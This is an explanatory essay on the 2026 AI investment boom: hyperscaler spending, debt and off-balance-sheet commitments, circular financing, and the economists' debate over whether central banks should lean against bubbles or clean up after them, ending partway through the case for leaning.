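# Should policymakers act against a possible bubble in AI investment?

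## The AI investment boom and the choices open to policymakers

The AI investment boom is the surge in spending since 2023 on data centres, specialised chips, electricity supply and companies that develop artificial intelligence. Most of the money comes from a few American technology groups. Those that run the largest data centres, including Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the owner of Google) and Meta (the owner of Facebook), are called hyperscalers. Until 2026 their profits covered most of the cost. They now also borrow heavily, as do the property developers, chip suppliers and start-ups around them.

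Central banks have become more worried as borrowing for AI has grown. In January 2026 Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees judged the risks to the economy and the financial system moderate in *Financing the AI boom*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. In late November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI finance as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In the autumn, 87% of 23 market contacts surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York named AI as a shock that worried them, up from 50% of 20 contacts in the spring, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). The samples are tiny, and some of the answers concerned AI-driven cyberattacks rather than share prices or loans. What governments and central banks should do, if anything, depends first on what is booming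 and who has promised to pay for it.

### Prices, buildings and debt

The fundamental value of an asset is the income it is expected to produce, discounted for time and risk. If the asset yields D₁ next year, D₂ the year after and so on, and investors want a return of r a year, its fundamental value is D₁/(1+r) + D₂/(1+r)² + … to the end of its life. A bubble is a rise in price above that value, sustained by buyers' hope of reselling at an even higher price.

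An investor who wants a return of 8% a year should pay about $67 million for a small data centre that will earn $10 million a year for ten years and then be worth nothing. If the price rises to $100 million because buyers expect to resell for $120 million next year, the extra $33 million is a bubble. If buyers pay $100 million because they expect the income to grow by 10% a year, the same calculation gives a value of about $101 million, and the price is fair. The building and the price are the same in both cases, and only the buyers' forecasts differ.

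In a middle case, buyers sincerely expect the growth but turn out to be wrong. This is not strictly a bubble, but the price falls just as far when the income fails to appear. Much of the official worry about AI concerns this case. In the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank, writes that current valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations". A policymaker can therefore have reason to prepare for a fall without first proving that prices are a bubble.

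Talk of an "AI bubble" usually combines high share prices, heavy physical investment and debt, which can occur separately. Fan (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, a summary of the Federal Reserve's November report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, notes that companies in the S&P 500 index of large American firms trade at a higher multiple of earnings than usual. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds is near the bottom of its historical range. Yet the ratio of share prices to next year's forecast profits has fallen over the past year because the forecasts rose. Whether shares look expensive therefore depends partly on whether one believes the forecasts. If share prices fall, shareholders are poorer and may spend less, but nobody defaults on a share, because it is not a promise to pay.

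Physical investment can be excessive even when shares are cheap. Companies may build more data centres than customers will ever fill and lose money on the idle buildings. Aldasoro and colleagues found that AI investment already accounted for a substantial share of economic growth at the start of 2026, so even a pause in building would reduce growth.

Debt passes losses from the people who made a bet to people who did not. Leverage, the use of borrowed money to hold assets, magnifies both gains and losses. Suppose the buyer of the $100 million data centre put in $20 million and borrowed $80 million. When the price drops back to $67 million, the buyer's stake is gone and the lenders are $13 million short. If the lenders had also borrowed, the shortfall passes to their own creditors. Aldasoro and colleagues observed that share prices had run far ahead of pricing in debt markets, which means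 that lenders were less convinced than shareholders. Some gap is natural, since lenders do not share in a spectacular success but bear much of the loss from a failure. The gap is still a useful reason not to treat share prices alone as the market's view of AI.

### The size of the boom

Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and machines. In 2026 Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's October 2026 article "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...". The total is as much as $740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. AI accounts for most of the increase, though some of the spending is for other things, such as Amazon's warehouses.

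The AI boom is usually compared to the American telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than they could use at the time. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, made the comparison in a November speech, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026), he said that the hyperscalers' cumulative investment and borrowing had not yet passed the totals of the telecom cycle that began in 1995. Fan's summary of the Fed report adds that the pace of investment may soon exceed that of the telecom cycle.

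Borrowing came late in the AI boom but has grown quickly. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed’s first close look at AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments*, an article for Fortune, reports the Fed's figures for "advanced computing", the label under which American official documents often place AI. The Fed counted more than $680 billion of new debt by October 2026, about five times the $130 billion in all of 2023. Advanced computing's share of the bonds issued by creditworthy companies outside finance rose from less than 6% in 2023 to about 31% in 2026. The Fed put outstanding public debt of this sort above $1.1 trillion and warned that private loans make the full total hard to measure.

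A narrower figure is the debt that the biggest technology firms record on their own books. Barr said this debt would pass $800 billion for the seven largest AI firms before the end of 2026, while EconoTimes, summarising the Fed's report, said it was already above that level by the middle of the year.

Who lends the money matters as much as how much they lend. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the sector, but much of the riskier debt sits with high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private credit funds, the last of which lend outside both the banks and the public bond market. In a paper for the ECB's annual forum on central banking, Slok (2026) regards the non-bank money as a strength. He argues that a pension fund that will not have to pay out for twenty years is a better owner of a twenty-year asset than a bank whose depositors can withdraw their money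 overnight. Slok is chief economist at Apollo, an investment firm that is itself a large private lender, and his argument applies better to the buildings that house AI hardware than to the hardware itself. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) puts the useful life of that hardware at only four to six years, so a twenty-year loan secured on chips would last several times as long as the chips.

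### One data centre, step by step

Meta's $27 billion Hyperion campus in Louisiana illustrates how a company can use a data centre without showing the debt that financed it. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the campus's ownership in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, a second Fortune article.

Meta formed a joint venture, a separate company, to own the campus instead of simply borrowing and building. Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, took 80% of the venture and Meta kept 20%. Outside investors then lent to the project by buying bonds that paid 6.58% a year and were rated A+, which signals a low chance of default.

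Lenders were willing to provide $27 billion against a half-built campus in Louisiana because Meta has agreed to rent it. Puga and five ECB colleagues (2026) write in *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* that the owners of such sites generally borrow against the payments that hyperscalers have promised, so the lender is in effect relying on the tenant's credit.

Rent alone may not repay the loan, because a tenant may leave when the lease ends. Hardware ages so quickly that companies prefer shorter leases, and lenders want protection for the years after. They get it from a residual value guarantee, which is a promise that the property will be worth at least a stated amount at a stated time, with the guarantor paying the difference if it is not. Meta has given one on the Louisiana campus, capped at about $28 billion. For example, if the guaranteed value were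 $20 billion in the year Meta moved out and the site then fetched only $12 billion, Meta would pay the missing $8 billion.

Meta rents the campus, guarantees its value and owns a fifth of it, but the debt does not appear as Meta's. The bonds are not Meta's borrowing, and because Blue Owl holds 80% of the venture, Meta does not include the venture's debts in its own accounts. The lease is not yet on Meta's books because American accounting rules recognise a lease only when the asset goes into use. Meta will record a liability once the lease starts, but it will be small because the lease is short. Companies record a liability for a guarantee when they think payment is probable, and Meta states in its filing, quoted in *How to Read an AI Headline* by the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), that payments "are not probable, and therefore no liability has been recorded to date".

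The arrangement breaks no rules, and Meta discloses it in its filings. But Meta would most likely give up the campus if demand for AI computing fell short, when other companies would be shedding data centres too and the site would fetch little. The guarantee would therefore come due when Meta would least want to pay it. Puga and the other ECB authors call such commitments "debt-like in economic terms" and expect that, if earnings disappoint, the debt would gradually move onto the hyperscalers' balance sheets. Lichtenberg cites the precedent of Citigroup, which in December 2007 took back $49 billion of assets from investment vehicles it had set up off its books.

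### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer, who spends the money on the supplier's products. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI start-up in return for shares, and the start-up spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, which may lead investors to raise their forecasts and bid up its shares, even though the chipmaker itself supplied the money. If the start-up later finds paying customers, the chipmaker has made a good investment. If it does not, the chipmaker has exchanged its chips for shares of little value.

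Barr put the cumulative equity stakes of big cloud companies and chip producers in AI developers and cloud start-ups at more than $100 billion, and said that the recipients use the money to buy or rent chips and computing from those same investors. Barr also offered some reassurance, saying that the stakes are a small part of the investors' balance sheets. The money is essential to the recipients, though, and they will need customers of their own before the investors stop funding them.

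The loop can increase profits as well as sales. When a start-up raises money at a higher valuation, its backers may mark up the shares they hold and count the gain as income. According to an ECB footnote that Lichtenberg reports, "other income" at Alphabet and Amazon comes from revaluing their stakes in Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude. Vujčić complains in the foreword that all this makes underlying demand "hard to gauge". An outsider cannot easily tell how many orders would remain if the suppliers stopped investing.

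Guarantees can serve the same purpose as shares. Makers of graphics chips promise lenders that chips pledged as collateral will keep a certain value, which lets customers borrow to buy them. The largest known guarantee covers a whole site, a campus in Ohio that the developer SB Energy is building and where OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is to pay rent. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, guaranteed up to $105 billion there in August 2026. Nvidia pays if the tenant becomes insolvent or fails to make up a missed payment. The guarantee takes effect as the leases begin and shrinks over twenty years.

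### Three trillion or four?

In November 2026 the Federal Reserve and the ECB both tried to add up the big technology companies' off-balance-sheet commitments. These are promises to pay, such as guarantees or leases that have not started, that a company does not record as debt in its accounts.

The Fed estimated commitments of more than $3 trillion for Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Over $1 trillion of that was leases signed but not begun. The remaining $2 trillion or more was guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer must pay whether or not it takes delivery. The ECB estimated more than $4 trillion as of the second quarter for the same seven companies plus Anthropic. The ECB also used a different method, so the gap of about $1 trillion is not evidence that commitments grew between the two publications, which came out within a week of each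 other.

The Fed warned that these figures are undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with debt, so setting either total beside the $800 billion of recorded debt can exaggerate the amount of hidden borrowing. One reason is that the totals count rent due years from now at face value. A company that will pay $100 million of rent a year for twenty years has promised $2 billion at face value, but at an interest rate of 6% that promise is worth about $1.15 billion today. A bond enters the accounts at roughly the sum borrowed, without future interest, while the undiscounted rent includes the equivalent of that interest.

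With debt, a company repays money it has already received and perhaps spent, whereas each payment on a lease or supply contract gets it electricity, chips or the use of a building. A guarantee may never cost anything, but the Fed's total includes the most the company could owe under it.

Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the Fed's total from the seven companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion, close enough for its breakdown to be useful. Leases yet to start came to $1.14 trillion, purchase and supply contracts to $1.93 trillion, and guarantees for other companies to $115 billion, about 4% of the total. The largest single item was Alphabet's $707 billion of contracts for supplies, energy and content, and content has little to do with data centres. Some of the commitments also overlap. The total includes both Meta's rent on the Louisiana campus and its guarantee of the buildings' value. A chip that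 a cloud company has ordered from Nvidia can also be counted in the cloud company's purchase contracts while its parts are counted in Nvidia's.

This reduces the headline number but does not remove the risk. The mid-2026 filings predate Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee in Ohio, which would lift guarantees to about 7% of the total. The count also leaves out the start-ups, tenants and developers whose failure would trigger the guarantees. Most importantly, purchase contracts are binding, so a company that has promised to buy chips and power for years cannot cut its spending quickly when revenue disappoints. Its suppliers have often borrowed in reliance on that promise. The totals show who would have obligations to whom in a downturn, but they are a poor estimate of losses.

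### Four positions, and who could act on them

Policymakers have four broad options. They could leave the boom alone and clean up after prices fall by cutting interest rates, lending and spending. They could lean against the boom by setting interest rates higher than inflation and employment require. They could target particular lenders, borrowers or contracts with rules such as limits on lending against chips or fuller disclosure of guarantees. Or they could let the boom run, as some favour because they think the investment is worth having even if many investors lose money on it.

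Moral hazard and safety work are also relevant to all four. Moral hazard is the extra risk people take when they expect someone else to bear the losses, so a firm promise to clean up after a crash may encourage the boom that precedes it. Safety work is the research, testing, monitoring and oversight meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. AI companies pay for much of it from funds that a crash would drain.

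No single authority could carry out any of these programmes whole.

| Tool | United States | Euro area | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | Federal Reserve | ECB | Bank of England |
| Bank capital rules | Federal Reserve, with two other federal bank regulators | ECB and national authorities, under EU law | Bank of England |
| Securities disclosure | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | National market regulators, under EU law | Financial Conduct Authority |
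| Taxes and subsidies | Congress, states and local governments | National governments and parliaments | Treasury and Parliament |
| Rescues | Federal Reserve for emergency loans; Treasury and Congress for public money | ECB and national central banks for loans; governments for public money | Bank of England for loans; Treasury for public money |

Interest rates are the quickest of these options to change and the bluntest, since they affect every borrower in the economy. The Federal Reserve also uses them to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, which its *Financial Stability Report* (May 2026) lists among the central bank's functions. The Fed and other central banks raised rates in 2026 as energy costs pushed up inflation.

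Macroprudential policy is regulation meant to keep the whole financial system safe. Its main tool is bank capital rules, which require banks to fund more of their lending with shareholders' money, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors do. Regulators can require extra capital in booms. In Britain, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee sets this policy. Capital rules affect private credit funds and life insurers only to the extent that they borrow from banks. In the United States, the main regulators of insurers are the states, not a federal agency.

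Authority over disclosure is similarly divided. The SEC can require companies to tell investors more about their guarantees, but the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body whose standards the SEC recognises, sets the accounting standard that keeps leases that have not yet started out of the debt figures. Taxes and subsidies affect data centres more directly than any financial rule does. Elected politicians set them, including, in America, those in states and counties that compete to attract data centres.

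## The case for waiting and cleaning up after a crash

Before the 2008 financial crisis, most central bankers thought they should not raise interest rates just to restrain an asset boom. Mishkin (2011), in *How Should Central Banks Respond to Asset-Price Bubbles?*, calls this the "Greenspan doctrine" because Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, argued strongly for it. Mishkin, a Columbia University economist who once supported the doctrine, describes the dispute as whether to "lean" against a boom or "clean" up after it. Both sides accept that central banks should respond when a boom raises inflation or employment. They disagree about whether rates should go higher still because asset prices look excessive.

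The case for cleaning up has four premises:

1. Officials cannot value assets better than markets can, so they cannot reliably tell a bubble from a justified rise in prices.
2. Interest rates affect the whole economy. A rise small enough to be safe will not stop a bubble in one sector, and a rise large enough to stop it will cause a recession.
3. A boom that matters to the wider economy shows up in spending and inflation, and central banks already respond to those.
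4. After prices fall, central banks can contain the damage by cutting rates and lending to institutions that are short of cash.

If all four hold, a central bank should set rates for inflation and employment alone. Waiting applies only to interest rates. In *Asset-Price "Bubbles" and Monetary Policy*, a speech from his first months on the Fed's board, Bernanke (2002) took "Use the right tool for the job" as his motto. He wanted regulators to act before any crash by making banks hold enough capital, testing their portfolios against large losses and improving company disclosure.

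### Why not raise rates early?

Bernanke doubts that officials can judge whether shares are overvalued. They can see a share's price, but even afterwards they cannot see the dividends that investors expected or the extra return that investors demanded for risk. To declare a bubble, the Fed would have to estimate both better than professional investors do.

In December 1996 the economists John Campbell and Robert Shiller told the Fed that American shares were overvalued. Their published figures implied that the S&P 500's fundamental value in early 1997 was about 250, a third of its actual level of about 750. In October 2002, after more than two years of falling prices, the index was still at 842. Bernanke thought that a central bank acting on the 1997 estimate might have done much more harm than good.

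The example casts more doubt on the size of the estimate than on the warning. Greenspan (2002) acknowledged in *Economic volatility* that shares did go on to rise far above a sustainable level. The S&P 500 went from 15 times earnings in 1995 to nearly 30 times in 2000. He calculated that faster profit growth could explain the whole rise only if profits grew two percentage points a year faster forever. But he made that judgment after the crash, and maintained that the Fed could not have been sure beforehand.

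Bernanke concedes that uncertainty alone does not justify doing nothing. A central bank that suspects a bubble could raise interest rates by an extra quarter or half a point as insurance, and some insurance is usually better than none. But he argues that this works only if a small rate rise makes a bubble somewhat smaller or less likely. Investors who expect to earn 10% or 20% a year will hardly notice a slightly higher rate, while ordinary borrowers will. He compared using rates against a bubble in one kind of asset to trying to "perform brain surgery with a sledgehammer". The case for waiting therefore depends more on interest rates being a blunt tool than on bubbles being hard to spot.

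Greenspan offered three episodes as evidence of that bluntness. The Fed raised rates by more than three percentage points in the year to February 1989, and share prices then rose. It raised them by three points in the year from February 1994, and share prices paused before climbing again. Between mid-1999 and May 2000 it raised them by one and a half points, which in his view did little to hold back share prices. This evidence is thin because nobody can observe how far prices would have risen without the increases, and the market peaked in March 2000, before the last round of increases ended.

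Kuttner (2011), in *Monetary Policy and Asset Price Volatility*, reports his finding with Bernanke that an unexpected one-percentage-point rise in interest rates lowers share prices by roughly 5%. That is small compared with a boom in which prices rise by 10% or more every year. A central bank would need a long series of rate increases to offset the boom.

Bernanke's warning about large rate increases is based on 1928 and 1929, when the Fed tried to stop speculation in shares. The New York Fed raised the rate at which it lent to banks from 3.5% to 6%, although consumer prices were falling slightly and the economy had barely left a recession. Output peaked in August 1929, two months before the crash. Bernanke concludes that tight money slowed the economy and that the slowdown helped bring down the market. The episode is not a clean test of raising rates to restrain a bubble, because the Fed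 was also worried about losing gold to France and later made the slump worse by letting prices fall. Tightening was also more dangerous when prices were falling than it is in 2026, when inflation is too high.

### Bernanke and Gertler's model

In *Monetary Policy and Asset Price Volatility* (2000), first presented in 1999, Bernanke and Gertler make the formal argument that central banks need only respond to inflation. They added a bubble to a standard model of the economy and compared several ways of setting interest rates.

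A bubble affects the economy mainly through companies' borrowing costs. Lenders cannot fully check how a company will use a loan, so they charge more than it would cost the company to use its own funds. This extra cost shrinks when the company has more of its own wealth at stake. A bubble raises the market value of the company's assets, which makes it look like a safer borrower, so it can borrow more cheaply and invest more. The extra spending raises profits and asset values, which lowers borrowing costs again. Economists call this loop the financial accelerator. When prices fall, the same process raises borrowing costs and reduces investment. Households also spend about four cents more for each extra dollar of share wealth, but this effect is smaller.

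Write Q for the fundamental value of capital and S for its market price, so that the bubble is S − Q. In each period the bubble has an even chance of bursting. If it survives, it grows according to

(S − Q) next period = (a/p) × R × (S − Q) now,

where p = 0.5 is the chance of survival, a = 0.98, and R is one plus the ordinary return on capital. The bubble therefore roughly doubles each period. In the main simulation it starts at 1% of fundamental value, reaches about 16% and then bursts. Investors know the odds but not the date.

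The central bank follows a rule:

interest rate = normal rate + β × expected inflation + ξ × (percentage by which share prices exceed their normal level).

Bernanke and Gertler tried two values of β, which sets how strongly the central bank responds to expected inflation. With β = 1.01, the bank raises interest rates barely more than expected inflation rises, so the real cost of borrowing hardly changes. With β = 2, it raises rates by two points for each one-point rise in expected inflation. They ran each version with no response to share prices (ξ = 0) and with ξ = 0.1, which adds one point to the interest rate when share prices are 10% above normal.

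They measured how much inflation and the output gap (the difference between actual output and what the economy can sustain) varied under each rule. Smaller numbers in the table mean a steadier economy. The last two columns show results without a bubble, when changes in productivity justify the changes in share prices.

| Response to inflation | Response to share prices | Bubble: output gap | Bubble: inflation | Productivity: output gap | Productivity: inflation |
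|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (β = 1.01) | None | 2.22 | 9.68 | 1.41 | 17.98 |
| Strong (β = 2) | None | 1.47 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Weak (β = 1.01) | Yes | 5.91 | 120.03 | 0.99 | 39.86 |
| Strong (β = 2) | Yes | 1.52 | 1.56 | 0.13 | 0.77 |

Under the weak rule that ignores share prices, inflation and output jump during the bubble, and when it bursts, output falls by more than it had risen. The strong rule prevents most of this. Companies and households expect the central bank to raise rates if inflation appears, so they spend less freely, and the bank moves rates less than under the weak rule.

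Adding a response to share prices to the weak rule produces by far the worst result in a bubble. Investors expect interest rates to stay high for as long as share prices do, which lowers the present value of future profits. This outweighs the stimulus from the bubble, so the economy shrinks during the boom. Bernanke and Gertler admit that this result may depend on investors looking implausibly far ahead.

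The two strong rules are the relevant ones for this dispute, because Bernanke described moderate advocates of leaning as first offsetting inflation fully and then tightening a little more. Adding a response to share prices to the strong rule barely changes the output gap. Inflation varies more, but it remains far steadier than under either weak rule. In the model, then, leaning against a pure bubble looks unnecessary but does fairly little harm. The objection to leaning is stronger when productivity also rises. When Bernanke and Gertler simulated a lasting productivity gain followed by a bubble, the response to share prices held output below what the economy could newly produce. A central bank that mistook real gains from AI for a bubble would make the same error.

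The economist Stephen Cecchetti and colleagues ran their own simulations in 2000 and found the opposite, that responding to asset prices could steady both output and inflation. According to Kuttner, Bernanke and Gertler replied in 2001 that those simulations assumed the central bank knew an unrealistic amount about whether a bubble existed and how long it would last.

The model also supports the claim that rate cuts can contain the aftermath, within limits. Even when Bernanke and Gertler made prices overshoot downwards after the bubble, the strong rule kept the slump small. Cutting companies' borrowing in the model from half of their capital to a quarter made the whole cycle markedly milder, which they took as a reason for regulation and taxes that discourage heavy borrowing. In 1999 they guessed that a 25% fall in share prices would do only temporary harm in the United States, where balance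 sheets were strong, but severe harm in Japan, where the banks were weak. They blamed much of Japan's long slump on its central bank, which by their estimate kept rates too high from late 1992 until at least the start of 1996.

### If interest rates can affect the bubble

In Bernanke and Gertler's model, the bubble has the same chance of bursting whatever the central bank does. They explain in a footnote that too little was known about how interest rates affect market psychology to assume anything else. Higher rates lower the fundamental part of the share price, but they cannot shorten the bubble. Advocates of leaning against bubbles want higher rates because they hope for a shorter or smaller bubble and a milder crash. Since the simulations exclude that benefit by assumption, they are not evidence against it.

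Suppose instead that higher rates raised the chance of bursting from 50% to 60% in each period and left the bubble's growth unchanged. The bubble must survive four periods to reach 16% of fundamental value, and the chance of that would fall from about 6% to under 3%. Higher rates would also reduce output and employment in every case, including those in which the bubble would soon have burst anyway.

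Raising rates early has a larger benefit if the central bank cannot cut them below zero after a crash. Kuttner describes a model of this case by the economists Tim Robinson and Andrew Stone, in which the central bank can shorten a bubble. In the model, the longer the bubble grows, the more likely the crash will be too large for rate cuts to offset, so raising rates early is worth some loss of output in the short run.

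A central bank should not necessarily keep interest rates higher throughout a bubble to restrain it. *How Should Monetary Policy Respond to Asset-Price Bubbles?*, by Gruen, Plumb and Stone, compares a sceptic, who assumes that asset prices will stay where they are, with an activist, who knows the odds that the bubble will grow or collapse. In the 2003 version, if policy cannot affect the bubble, the activist sets tighter policy than the sceptic for three years, the same policy in the fourth and looser policy after that. If higher rates make a collapse more likely, the activist's policy depends on the underlying chance of collapse. At 20% a year, the activist stays tighter than the sceptic for all six years considered. At 40%, the activist turns looser after two or three years, depending on how strongly rates affect the bubble.

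The advice reverses because rate rises take time to slow the economy, so late in a bubble their full effect may arrive together with the crash. Defenders of waiting therefore still have an argument even if higher rates can end a boom. A central bank that does not know how soon the boom would have ended anyway may raise them at the worst moment.

### Waiting in the AI boom

In December 2025 the consultancy Capital Economics applied this view to AI in *Should central banks do more about the "AI bubble"?* It thought worries about a bubble were unlikely to drive interest rates in the near term, because bubbles are hard to identify and share prices are hard to manage without side effects. If a correction came, it expected central banks to supply cash to institutions that could not borrow it elsewhere, tighten regulation and possibly cut rates, much as they did after the dotcom bubble.

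The Fed has since raised rates, but because of inflation. Its rate-setting committee voted unanimously for an increase in September 2026, according to the Levy Economics Institute's *If at First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try Again* (2026). The columnist Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, argues that AI is now adding to inflation. If so, policymakers who follow the doctrine of waiting would raise rates to counter that added inflation, which would also restrain the AI boom somewhat without anyone having to decide whether it is a bubble.

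Commentators disagree about whether the restraint reaches AI. Hoffman (2026), in *The AI boom doesn’t answer to the Fed*, notes that the AI giants have kept borrowing as rates rise. This supports the claim that interest rates are a blunt tool, but it weakens the argument that controlling inflation will also restrain the boom. If AI companies keep spending regardless, the Fed must reduce inflation by squeezing house buyers and smaller businesses. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, holds that the restraint does reach AI, and Estrada (2026), in *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh’s warning to AI investors*, reports that investors have become choosier about which projects to finance. Both accounts may be right, since a hyperscaler with large profits can absorb a higher rate more easily than a developer who borrows most of the cost of a building.

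Cleaning up may also be harder than the model implies, although higher rates do leave the Fed more room to cut. In Bernanke and Gertler's simulations, a crash lowers output and inflation together, so a rate cut helps with both. If AI shares crashed while energy costs were still pushing inflation up, the strong anti-inflation rule that performs best in the model could require high rates during a slump.

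Debt also weakens the case for waiting. Mishkin came to distinguish bubbles that rest on optimism alone, such as the one in technology shares in the late 1990s, from those driven by credit. In a credit-driven bubble, rising prices encourage lending against the asset, which raises prices further, and lenders take losses when the bubble bursts. After 2008 he judged these bubbles far costlier to clean up, but also easier to spot, because regulators can see lending standards slipping. He argued that policymakers should rely first on macroprudential rules and keep interest rates in reserve in case lobbying weakens those rules. The AI boom has become more like a credit-driven bubble as borrowing to fund it has grown.

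Mishkin added that the moral hazard in a promise to clean up pushes firms towards the same bets, because a central bank cuts rates only when many of them are in trouble at once.

Bernanke changed his view less. As Fed chair in January 2010, he still called monetary policy a blunt tool and said that raising rates enough to restrain house prices in 2003 or 2004 could have seriously weakened the economy. In later remarks he stood by his 2002 speech but said he had an open mind. He found it hard to imagine raising rates much in a weak economy to address trouble in one financial sector, but thought the case for slightly tighter policy might be better in an expansion with a credit boom. The United States in late 2026, with rates already rising and AI companies borrowing heavily, looks more like that expansion.

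## The case for raising interest rates against the boom

Advocates of raising interest rates against a bubble argue that a small rise does some good even if it cannot end the boom. They add that a dangerous boom can grow for years without causing inflation, and that rate cuts after each crash help cause the next one. Bernanke judged in 2002 that raising rates against a bubble was unlikely to work in practice.

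### Pricking, leaning and declining to cut

Critics of leaning against a boom often imagine a harsher policy than its advocates propose. Suppose, for illustration, that inflation and employment call for an interest rate of 4%.

| Policy | What the central bank does | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Pricking | Raises the rate to 7%, or as far as it takes | Make prices fall now |
| Leaning | Holds the rate at 4.25% or 4.5% while the boom lasts | Slow borrowing and spending, so that the boom and the crash are smaller |
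| Declining to cut | Keeps the rate at 4% when share prices drop, unless the drop changes the outlook for inflation or jobs | Avoid insuring investors against losses |
| Ordinary policy | Sets the rate at 4% | Steady inflation and high employment |

Sushil Wadhwani, a fund manager who sat on the Bank of England's rate-setting committee from 1999 to 2002, defends only modest leaning against bubbles in *Should Monetary Policy Respond to Asset Price Bubbles?* (2008). Some object that only a recession would end a bubble. He replies that the aim of leaning is to make output and inflation steadier than they would otherwise be, not to end the bubble, so it can succeed even if the bubble survives.

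The least demanding option for officials is to avoid cutting rates further than inflation and employment justify, which they can do without deciding whether a bubble exists. The same restraint applies to cuts made in expectation of productivity gains from AI. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, for the Associated Press, that Warsh, the Fed's chair, used to suggest that AI could let the economy grow faster without more inflation, which might allow lower rates. If the Fed cut rates before the productivity gains arrived, it would make borrowing for data centres cheaper based on the same forecast that investors are already betting on.

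### Steadying the economy

*Asset Prices and Central Bank Policy* (2000), by Stephen Cecchetti, Hans Genberg, John Lipsky and Sushil Wadhwani, set out the modern case for raising interest rates against a boom. They proposed raising rates modestly when asset prices climb above their estimated fundamental value and lowering them modestly when prices fall below it, without aiming for a particular level of share or house prices. A bubble leads companies to build too much and households to spend too much, and both cut back sharply when it bursts. Small adjustments to rates would offset part of the excess and part of the slump that follows.

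Targeting inflation may not be enough to make a central bank raise interest rates against a boom. Wadhwani uses a model by the economists Christopher Kent and Philip Lowe to explain why. Suppose a bubble has an even chance of lasting another year. If it lasts, the extra spending takes inflation to 4%. If it bursts, the slump takes inflation to zero. The average is 2%, which is the target, so a central bank that responds only to expected inflation leaves its interest rate unchanged. Yet it will miss its target by two points either way, and if the bubble lasts, it will face the same choice a year later with a bigger bubble.

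A slightly higher rate might change the two outcomes to 3% and 0.5%. Average inflation would then be 1.75%, a little below target, and the economy would swing less. Advocates of raising rates accept that small shortfall to avoid a larger one. Critics who judge the policy only by whether it keeps forecast inflation on target will always conclude that it fails.

Bernanke and Gertler got the opposite result in their simulations, and they thought Cecchetti and his co-authors had assumed that the central bank would know too much. Wadhwani stands by the original results, provided the central bank can distinguish a price rise that starts in the asset market from one that reflects better productivity. He also thinks that simulations on both sides understate the benefit of raising rates against a boom. They leave out the extra caution of investors who expect the central bank to do so, and the waste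 when companies build things that nobody needs, as many internet firms did in 1999 and 2000.

Wadhwani agrees that bubbles are hard to identify but denies that this problem is unique to raising interest rates against them. Officials must forecast spending to forecast inflation, and that requires a view on whether share prices will hold. If they decline to judge share prices, they are in effect assuming that the prices are right. He recalls that in early 2000, when technology shares peaked, some of his colleagues at the Bank of England resisted allowing for weak corporate investment after a crash.

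Central banks also act on other estimates that can turn out to be badly wrong, such as the output gap, and few people argue that they should ignore it for that reason. Wadhwani cites the economist Athanasios Orphanides, who compared American estimates of the output gap made at the time with later revisions. For 1980 to 1992, the original estimates put output on average 4% below what the economy could sustain. By 1994 that figure had been revised to 1.6%. This error would have led a central bank that mechanically followed a standard rule to set its interest rate more than a percentage point too low.

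This is a good answer to the claim that uncertainty justifies ignoring a bubble. It is less helpful in deciding how far to lean against the AI boom, because AI may both raise productivity and be overpriced. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026), for the September meeting of its rate-setting committee, report the staff's judgment that higher profits and profit forecasts explained all of the year's rise in share prices. An official applying Wadhwani's condition would therefore find little in share valuations alone to lean against. The argument for leaning would have to be that the profit forecasts are too high or that the debt is the problem.

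Wadhwani gives less weight than the previous section did to the finding of Gruen and his co-authors that rate rises may take effect just as a bubble bursts. He accepts that a central bank that leans against bubbles will sometimes tighten when it should have eased. But he notes that leaning gives better results in all of their scenarios once the waste caused by a bubble is counted as a loss. His argument therefore depends heavily on how wasteful a bubble is. Many of the fibre-optic cables laid in the 1990s were used later, whereas AI chips may be obsolete before new customers arrive.

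### Credit booms and repeated rescues

A second argument is mainly about debt. In 2002 Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, argued that financial trouble can build up while inflation is low and steady. The danger comes when lending and share or house prices both run well above trend, because lenders are then relying on collateral whose price may not last. Either one alone is no great threat. Borio and Lowe thought a central bank should sometimes respond even if its inflation forecast alone would not justify it.

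Their colleague William White, formerly the same institution's economic adviser, developed the argument after the 2008 crisis. In *Should Monetary Policy “Lean or Clean”?*, White (2009) attacks the orthodox view that central banks "can't lean, but can clean". He claims that higher interest rates can restrain a credit boom, and that repeatedly cutting rates after crashes feeds the next boom.

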